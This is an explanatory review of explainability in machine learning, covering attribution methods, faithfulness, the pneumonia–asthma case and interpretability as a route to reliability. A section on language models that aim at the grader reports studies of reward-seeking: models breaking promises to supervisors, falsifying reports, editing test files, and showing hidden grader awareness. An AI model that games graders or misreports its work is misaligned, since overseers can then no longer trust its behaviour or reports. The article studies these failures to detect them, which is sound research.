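# Explainability and Its Relation to Trust, Robustness, Transferability, Reproducibility, Safety and Accountability in Machine Learning

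## What explanations of a model are and which properties they are asked to support

Explainability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand how or why a model produces its outputs. Many researchers call this interpretability. The earliest AI systems ran on rules that a person could read. Deep neural networks have millions of adjustable numbers instead of readable rules. Interest in explaining such models spread among researchers from about 2017, according to a publication count in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019).

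People usually want an explanation of a model for some further purpose. A hospital wants to know that a diagnostic model is safe, and a rejected loan applicant wants grounds to object. Explainability is distinct from these goals. Engineers can understand a model completely and find that it is dangerous, and a model may work well for years without anyone understanding it. Whether explaining a model helps to make it safe or fair, or at least to check whether it is, depends first on what an explanation is.

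### Training and testing a model

Most of the debate concerns supervised learning, in which developers fit a model to examples whose right answers they already know. A lender, for instance, has records of past borrowers. Each record holds some features x, such as the borrower's debts and years in a job, and a label y, which records whether the borrower repaid. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the training task as

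h* = arg min (1/n) Σ S(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The learning algorithm searches a family of candidate models h for the one with the smallest average error over the n training examples. The loss function S assigns a number to each error. For numerical predictions it is often the squared difference, so predicting 30 when the truth is 34 gives a loss of 16. Linear regression is one of the rare cases with an exact solution. For a neural network, the algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step and usually doesn't reach the best possible model.

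A low training loss may only mean that the model has memorised its examples, so developers hold some back as a test set. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes how developers usually split the examples at random, so that both parts come from the same distribution (the same mix of cases), and judge how well the model generalises by the gap between its performance on the two parts. The test score therefore estimates performance on further cases of the same kind. If the cases the model meets in use differ from those in the data, which is called distribution shift, the estimate may no longer be accurate. This can happen when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change, or when a model's own decisions alter the environment it was meant to predict.

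In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton describes a collection of images in which only basketballs are orange. A classifier trained on these images may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will also do well on held-out images, since basketballs are the only orange objects there too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on sound features and the other on brittle ones. Test scores cannot distinguish such models until the tests include a case where their outputs differ.

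### Transparent models and post hoc explanations

Developers can make a model understandable in two ways. They can build a transparent model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation, such as a short list of if-then rules. Or they can apply a separate method to a trained model of any complexity to produce a post hoc explanation of what it does. Post hoc explanations include written justifications, heat maps over images, and displays of similar past cases.

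Papers use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable" differently. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, follow Cynthia Rudin in calling the first route interpretable and the second explainable machine learning. For Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, interpretability concerns the structure of a model, and explainability concerns whether that structure can be mapped onto knowledge of the subject. By their definitions, a network is interpretable but not explainable if a physicist can see which visual patterns a layer responds to but cannot connect them to any physical quantity.

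Transparency itself comes in several strengths, and Lipton distinguishes three.

- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
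- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and for deep networks they lack such guarantees.

A model's type does not guarantee that it is simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent. No one could simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and Lipton notes that a compact neural network might be the more transparent of the two. Readable weights can also be unstable. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require this, since a person could step through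 a tiny neural network by hand even if its training was not guaranteed to produce a unique result.

### Explaining one output or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the patterns in a model as a whole, while a local explanation gives the reasons for a single output. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use the key features governing galaxy formation as a global example and the rejection of a particular loan application as a local one.

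A surrogate model is a post hoc technique in which a simple model, such as a small decision tree, is trained to imitate the complex one. Burkart and Huber express this by replacing the true label in the training formula with the complex model's output. A good surrogate therefore also copies the complex model's mistakes, such as calling the orange traffic cone a basketball. A global surrogate imitates the model over the whole dataset, while a local one imitates it only in the neighbourhood of one case.

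Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. A linear model with two features is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that a lender computes

risk = 20 + 0.4 × (debt ratio in per cent) − 1.5 × (years in current job).

The average applicant has a debt ratio of 30 and six years in the job, which gives a risk of 20 + 12 − 9 = 23. Another applicant, with a debt ratio of 50 and two years in the job, has a risk of 20 + 20 − 3 = 37. The attribution must divide the extra 14 points between the two features. For linear models, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Debt receives 0.4 × (50 − 30) = 8 points and years in the job −1.5 × (2 − 6) = 6 points, which add up to 14. These scores depend on the point of comparison.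 An applicant with a debt ratio of exactly 30 would get a score of zero for debt, although the model uses every applicant's debt ratio.

More complicated models need a more general rule, and many methods use the Shapley value from game theory. The analyst reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. In the example above, the order makes no difference. For images, attribution methods score each pixel, often by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it, and display the scores as a saliency map. Such scores show which inputs matter but, as Barez and colleagues point out, not how the network represents those inputs or uses them from layer to layer.

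Mechanistic interpretability studies that inner calculation by working out what a network's internal parts compute, and one of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder. The activity of a network at one layer is a list of numbers, h. A common view is that each position in the list responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes h hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list, z, and its decoder, D, is trained to rebuild h from z. Training minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in z, so that almost all the entries of z are zero for any one input. Researchers also call these entries features, though they are internal to the network and not inputs. To name a feature, they collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what those inputs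 have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports such a decomposition of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The decomposition is approximate, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does.

### Faithfulness, and the difference between the model and the world

An explanation of a model can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that it must be distinguished from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They give the example of a system in which one component makes a prediction and another, trained on explanations written by humans, justifies it. The justification may read well, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the first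 component made the prediction. If a judge consulting a forecast of reoffending mistakes such a justification for the model's reasoning, its plausibility makes the problem worse.

A user study showing that an explanation is useful does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model decided.

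They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find inputs on which the two deviate. In practice, the explanation needs to be faithful enough for a given model, task and range of inputs. Measuring this is hard because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still lists the problem as open.

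Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes the model, while many people who ask for one want to learn about the world. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) distinguishes scores that explain a trained model from scores that explain a natural phenomenon, such as what raises the risk of a disease. Chen and colleagues describe attributions as true to the model or true to the data. Suppose that in the lender's example high debt and short tenure go together, so that applicants with a debt ratio of 50 average four years in the job and applicants with two years in the job average a debt ratio of 40. Learning the debt ratio first now raises the expected risk from 23 to 34, because it also gives information about tenure, and learning tenure then adds only 3. In the other order, tenure raises the risk from 23 to 33 and debt adds 4. Averaging over both orders gives debt 7.5 points and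 tenure 6.5, whereas the earlier method gave 8 and 6 for the same model, applicant and total.

The second method can assign importance to a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The data-true attributions still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features that the model does use.

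The better method depends on the question. In a second experiment, on loans from the company LendingClub, Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with those that the attribution ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster under the model-true ranking, which is the result a rejected applicant would care about. For genetics, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the data-true ranking recovered more of the 40. They could check this only because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves. With a real disease, a ranking that shares credit among correlated genes gives biologists a list of candidates, which they must test by experiment to find the causes.

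### Three lists of what explanations are for

In 2016, Lipton collected five aims of interpretability from the literature and attributed the demand for it to a mismatch between what training optimises and what people need. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim named seven properties that interpretability might help to confirm. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed some 400 contributions and identified nine goals. The comparison below covers all three lists and adds safety, accountability and reproducibility.

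| Property | In plain words | Lipton | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | People have confidence in the model | Yes | Yes | Yes, as trustworthiness |
| Causality | The model's patterns match causes in the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | The model does not discriminate | Yes, with ethics | Yes | Yes |
| Transferability | What the model learned holds in a new setting | Yes | No | Yes |
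| Robustness | Performance survives changed inputs or conditions | Under transferability | Yes | Under "confidence" |
| Reliability | The model performs as required, consistently | No | Yes | Under "confidence" |
| Privacy | Sensitive data stay protected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Informativeness | People learn something useful for a decision | Yes | No | Yes |
| Usability | People can do their task with the system | No | Yes | Partly, as accessibility and interactivity |
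| Safety | Using the model does not cause unacceptable harm | No | Outside the seven | No |
| Accountability | Somebody answers for the decisions | Only contestability, under fairness | Only a right to explanation, outside the seven | Separately, under "responsible AI" |
| Reproducibility | Repeating the procedure gives the same result | No | No | Only stability, under "confidence" |

Only trust, causality and fairness appear on all three lists, and even these terms can be defined differently. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system trusted if its users have confidence in it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take trust to mean confidence that the model will act as intended. Lipton asks what trust could mean beyond accuracy, since if it meant only accuracy, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust without any explanation.

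The technical properties overlap. Lipton discusses deliberately altered images under transferability, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt, merging earlier lists, put reliability, robustness and transferability into a single entry. Grouping them is convenient, but a model that tolerates noise in its inputs may still fail in a different hospital. Burkart and Huber extend Lipton's list to include accountability as a separate property. On reproducibility in the sciences, Gambhir and colleagues argue that researchers must be able to understand one another's workflows in order to repeat them.

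Some authors call trust the primary aim of explainable AI, but when Barredo Arrieta and colleagues group works by the goal they pursue, they list only nine under trustworthiness. They list seven under causality and one under privacy, while informativeness and transferability have by far the longest entries. They also assign each goal an audience, such as regulators for fairness and data scientists for transferability, because an explanation that is clear to one group may mean nothing to another. *Position* (2026) finds that post hoc tools have had limited impact among developers, domain experts and decision-makers.

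The claims behind these lists also differ in strength. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that interpretability can help people judge, qualitatively, whether a model has the other properties, and they note that research on fairness and privacy flourished once it had formal definitions, without needing interpretability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues go further in places and describe explainability as a capacity to reach and guarantee fairness. An explanation that exposes a biased model is enough to support the weaker claim, but guaranteeing fairness would also require someone to repair the model and show that the repair worked.

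## Mismatched objectives and the demand for explanations

Developers can compute a test score for any supervised model using only its predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers from this that people who have the score but still ask for an explanation probably want something the score leaves out. In Lipton's view, the demand for interpretability arises when performance on a test set doesn't reflect the consequences of using the model in the real world. The inference isn't conclusive because, as Lipton also notes, some people may just feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no purpose.

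Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the need for explanations comes from an incomplete formulation of the problem, in which something people want is missing from the mathematics, so the algorithm cannot optimise it and the test cannot measure it. A mismatched objective, meaning a training goal that differs from what the people using the model want, is one of their five cases. The others are scientific understanding, since nobody can state completely what counts as knowledge; safety, since nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail; ethics, since a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode; and trade-offs between well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy. Their account therefore also covers developers who train on the right objective but cannot test the result fully. In their view, ad servers, postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems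 need no explanations, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long study and use have validated the system.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers who combine several sensor readings to locate a missile may be unsure of its position, but they can calculate how unsure they are and reason formally with the result. A small dataset creates this kind of uncertainty, and more data reduces it. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size that the error bars do not include and that may remain however much data is added.

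### Where the training goal and the real goal diverge

Sometimes the objective omits a goal altogether. An employer wants a hiring algorithm to choose productive people and to act legally and ethically, but Lipton points out that developers usually cannot optimise ethics and legality directly. If a consideration appears in neither the labels nor the loss function, it has no influence on the choice of model during training.

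In other cases the system optimises a proxy for the goal. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Suppose one drug lowers cholesterol by 40 per cent but only half of patients take it, while another lowers it by 30 per cent and 90 per cent of patients take it. A system that counts only the effect on patients who take the drug will recommend the first, although the second gives a larger average reduction across all patients (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent).

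Researchers may also want to identify causes when training finds only correlations. A medical study may aim to find out whether smoking causes cancer, but the learning algorithm will use any association that reduces error, even if an unobserved third factor produces it. Similarly, an engineer who studies engine data to build a better car may want to know what causes failures and have little interest in just predicting them.

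Finally, using a model can change the conditions it learned from. Lipton mentions crime forecasts that send more police to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and credit scores that borrowers learn to manipulate. A borrower who owes 3,000 dollars on a credit limit of 6,000 is using 50 per cent of the available credit. If the bank raises the limit to 10,000, the figure falls to 30 per cent and the score may improve, though the borrower is no better able to repay. The credit-scoring company FICO cites interpretability as a reason for using a simple model, and both FICO and its competitor Experian suggest guides to improving one's score. In this case, understanding the model may make the mismatch worse by helping borrowers manipulate their scores.

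### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a hospital project from the mid-1990s that combined several of these problems. Its researchers wanted to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. This would save money and be safer for low-risk patients, who can catch infections in hospital.

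Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

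The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But without hospital care, their risk was much higher. A triage system that followed the rule would have sent home patients like those who had survived because of intensive care.

The neural networks were trained on the same kind of records, so the researchers assumed the networks had learned the pattern too. They knew of several possible repairs, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had also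 learned that asthma was protective, but they could change the asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, to see whether a readable model could match less readable ones. They used a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

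Here p is the probability of death and β₀ sets the baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. The model adds up these contributions, so a doctor can inspect them one by one. It had 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs. On 4,352 held-out patients it reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The comparison did not include a neural network. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they may have been slightly more accurate than this model.

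The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk. Its users could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions as a whole. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two problems that the original study had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and recommended investigating before editing the terms.

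This is good evidence that a transparent model can reveal a fault that doesn't show up in a test score. The evidence that editing the model fixes the fault is weaker, because Caruana and colleagues did not test an edited model on new patients. They could not have tested it properly on the old records either. Few asthmatic patients in those records died, so a model that correctly rated them as high-risk would have scored worse.

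### Why more data would not have helped

Some purely illustrative numbers make the mechanism clearer. Suppose that 10,000 people with pneumonia come to a hospital each year and that 1,000 of them have asthma. The 9,000 others receive ordinary hospital care, and 10 per cent of them die. All the asthmatic patients go to intensive care, where 5 per cent die. If they went home, 20 per cent would die. The model learns the risk as it appears in the records:

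P(death | asthma) = P(intensive care | asthma) × P(death | asthma, intensive care) + P(home | asthma) × P(death | asthma, home) = 1 × 0.05 + 0 × 0.20 = 0.05.

In the records, patients with asthma have half the risk of death of other patients. The model will also do well on held-out patients, because the hospital sent those with asthma to intensive care as well. If the hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent, all 1,000 asthmatic patients go home and 200 of them die, where previously 50 did. Deaths among the other patients stay at 900, so the total rises from 950 to 1,100.

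With 1,000 asthmatic patients, the standard error of the 5 per cent estimate is about 0.7 percentage points, and with 100,000 it would be about 0.07. More data of the same kind would therefore reduce the hospital's uncertainty about the 5 per cent. The data would still be incomplete, because the records contain no asthmatic patient who went home, and so the hospital could not use them to estimate the 20 per cent. A randomised trial could supply the missing cases, but Caruana and colleagues note that withholding care from patients to obtain better data is usually unethical.

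Retraining wouldn't solve the problem either. The next year's records would show 20 per cent of asthmatic patients dying, so the new model would rate them high-risk. If the hospital then sent them to intensive care again, the following year's records would once more make asthma look protective.

### Language models that aim at the grader

The mismatch in the pneumonia project came from the records, but in today's language models it can come from the scoring used in training. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often automatic) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For programming tasks, the grader may run a set of tests on the code. A model can score well by doing what its developers intended or by doing whatever the grader rewards, and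 the outputs are identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here can mean just a disposition to act as if something were true. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, in which a model scores highly through actions its designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward by spinning a boat, with no concept of a grader. Conversely, a language model might refrain from cheating on a test only because a grader would probably catch it. That model is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its developers wish.

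To distinguish between the two explanations of good behaviour, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too. They trained the models on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. These documents described what the party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise a test. OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of such behavioural tests.

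Each measurement used two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain feature f in computer code, such as double quotation marks, and that another party, such as the users, prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The opposition matters because a model that learns only of the grader's taste may infer that users share it, and follow it for their sake. If R is the share of outputs that contain the feature, the measured gap is

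logit R(grader for f, users against) − logit R(grader against f, users for),

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithmic scale keeps the measure from flattening out when a feature is already very common or very rare.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, though it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader on three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages. The gaps between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively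 little, which suggests that the model had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by using that tool. The percentages show how often it broke the promise.

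| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the logarithmic scale, the gap rises from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87 per cent is close to the rate at which the late model broke its promise before it read any of the documents, so most of the effect came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its promises, but apparently because of what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

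Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

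The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe extensively to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could also reflect a poor set-up.

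Theorists have begun to ask when the effect should appear. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* offers the more specific hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy mathematical model, sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any task, whereas a trick for editing one kind of test file helps only where such files exist.

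If the hypothesis is right, a common remedy may not work. Developers can often break a model's reliance on a misleading pattern by adding cases in which the pattern fails, such as orange traffic cones for the classifier that had seen only orange basketballs. But a model that correctly anticipates its grader also scores well on the added cases, so training does not penalize the strategy.

Explanations might help here if they showed why a model behaved well. A model's written reasoning shows this only partly. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. The network's internal activity can provide further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in around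 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Detecting such hidden decision rules is itself a safety problem.

### What the reader of an explanation must already know

Even a complete account of what a model uses does not include the standard for judging the model. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its existing care needs the asthma term exactly as the model learned it, but one deciding whom to send home needs a term with the opposite sign. A doctor cannot tell from the curve which of these purposes the model is meant for.

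The project's researchers noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. Other terms are harder to judge. In the 2015 model, the risk of death jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but that it could also be an artefact of the model. They warn against interpreting any of the curves as causal, since adding or removing features would change them.

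Experts cannot always put what they want into the training objective and skip the explanation, because it is often easier to recognise a bad rule than to anticipate it. A doctor might never think to specify that asthma must not lower the predicted risk, but would see at once that a rule linking asthma to lower risk is dangerous. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe explanations as one way to make the effects of gaps in the problem formulation visible. Someone still has to notice those effects, and the suspicious terms for lung disease and chest pain went unrecognised for two decades.

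Correcting a fault can take more knowledge than spotting it. In the illustrative hospital, deleting the asthma term would raise an asthmatic patient's predicted risk from 5 to about 10 per cent, which is still only half the risk the patient would face if sent home. The correct term would make the patient's log-odds about 0.8 higher than those of a patient without asthma, and a doctor would have to get that number from a source other than the hospital's records. When goals conflict, as privacy and accuracy can, even someone who fully understands the model and the patients still has a choice to make. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that people may have to make it case by case.

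## The argument that interpretability makes models more reliable

In the pneumonia project, a fault that the test scores had missed came to light because researchers could read a rule and knew enough about asthma to distrust it. People who ask for explanations often hope for the same result with other models. The case that interpretability improves reliability, a model's consistency over the conditions in which people use it, rests on four premises:

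1. Tests miss some of a model's faults.
2. An explanation shows the model's real reasons.
3. People can recognise bad reasons.
4. Developers can repair a fault once someone has recognised it.

If these premises hold, a model that people have explained, reviewed and repaired will fail less often than one they have only tested. The improvement comes from the review and repair, so interpretability alone does not imply reliability. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes the same point about robustness and trust. Understanding a model gives people an argument for or against relying on it, but that understanding "yields clarity, not a guarantee".

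### Tests, track records and assumptions

Critics of the argument generally accept that tests miss some faults, but reply that a good enough record of performance can justify relying on a model that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. London holds that when knowledge of causes is patchy, as it often is in medicine, checking whether something works can matter more than explaining how it works.

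Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a similar view of computer simulations. They argue that scientists may trust a simulation they cannot follow if the process behind it usually gives correct results. Their evidence for this reliability includes validation tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability is a clear or useful concept. According to a summary in the practitioner magazine ACM Queue, Krishnan argues that researchers should concentrate on their end goals, for which interpretability is only one possible means.

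Aircraft collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim count among the systems validated through long study and use, fits this view well. A few measurable quantities, such as distance, altitude and closing speed, describe most encounters between two aircraft, so engineers can say fairly precisely which cases they have covered, whereas a hospital cannot list its future patients in this way.

A system's track record covers only the conditions in which the system was used. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases without a failure. If the cases are independent and come from a fixed mix, its failure rate is below about 0.03 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Now suppose the system fails only on a rare kind of case, which makes up one case in 20,000, and fails on half of those. Its true failure rate is then 0.0025 per cent, and about 78 per cent of records of this length would contain no failure.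 If the system moves to a place where the rare kind makes up 10 per cent of cases, its failure rate rises to 5 per cent, which no one could have predicted from the record alone.

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, makes the objection more generally. For any prediction about the future, however strange, some model fits all past data and makes that prediction, so data alone cannot establish which model to trust. Physicists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before they found conditions in which the laws fail. In machine learning, past results may also overstate a model's reliability, because researchers test many networks on the same few popular datasets and may design a new network after reading papers that used the test data. They are also more likely to publish successes than failures.

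Scorzato concludes that a model's reliability depends on its assumptions, by which he means everything needed to reproduce its predictions. For a logistic regression, these are mainly a list of features, since the data then determine the best weights. For a deep network, they include the starting values of the parameters and the details of training, because nobody knows which of them matter. To estimate a model's errors, scientists must first agree on a class of rival models that could also be right. The more complicated the assumptions, the harder it is to say which rivals belong in the class. Scorzato equates interpretability with the simplicity of the assumptions, so he calls it a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability.

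This argument supports simple models, or rules that specify when a network's results are stable. It gives little support to post hoc explanations, because a saliency map doesn't reduce the number of assumptions in a network. Scorzato doesn't require anyone to follow a calculation step by step, since a few equations can determine a simulation that takes millions of operations. He treats simplicity as a surrogate for something that nobody can assess directly. He doesn't dismiss deep networks, because no simpler scientific model exists for most of their tasks. He thinks an independent check can establish reliability instead, as when chemists test a drug that a model has proposed.

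An explanation is also limited by past experience. Doctors know from earlier patients that asthma is dangerous, and an explanation helps because it lets them apply this knowledge to a model whose data lack the relevant cases. Durán and Formanek also count expert knowledge among the grounds for trust, so the disagreement is partly about whether experts can use that knowledge without seeing how the model works.

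### Whether explanations show the model's real reasons

Researchers once judged saliency maps largely by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird looked like a good explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depended on the model at all. The simplest maps they studied show the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to each pixel. Guided backpropagation changes this calculation by setting negative values to zero on the way back through the network.

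One test replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same.

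In another test, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 per cent of the training labels but did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The maps that changed least in these tests also resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained model.

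Some methods produced maps that looked much the same after several layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores had changed, so the maps no longer marked the same pixels as counting for or against the answer. Someone who looked only at the overall shape would have missed this.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made many researchers more careful, but its findings about particular methods were not final. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the same method can fail on some images and pass on others. On pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, gave a visibly different map for a random network, and passed. But passing is weak evidence, because a map may change whenever the model changes and still misrepresent how the model works.

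Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the reasons inside the network, and in 2026 several groups criticised how they infer them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If researchers can predict from one layer's activity whether the model will refuse, the information is present in that layer. But the model may not use it there, because something in an earlier layer could affect both the activity and the refusal.

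Researchers can go further by changing the activity and checking whether the model still refuses. This shows that the change affects refusal on the prompts they tried, but not that they have found the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new prompts written to get round the refusal. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later parts of a network can partly compensate when researchers disable an earlier part. The observed effect then combines what the disabled part did with how the rest of the network responded.

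Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe an experiment in which researchers changed a network's activity along the direction that supposedly represented a feature. The model's behaviour changed as expected, but changing the activity along an unrelated direction had the same effect. Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification", meaning that a proposed mechanism may pass a test that other mechanisms would also pass.

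One audit covered ten papers, chosen to represent four kinds of method, and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five of the papers treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so it doesn't show whether the main texts include one.

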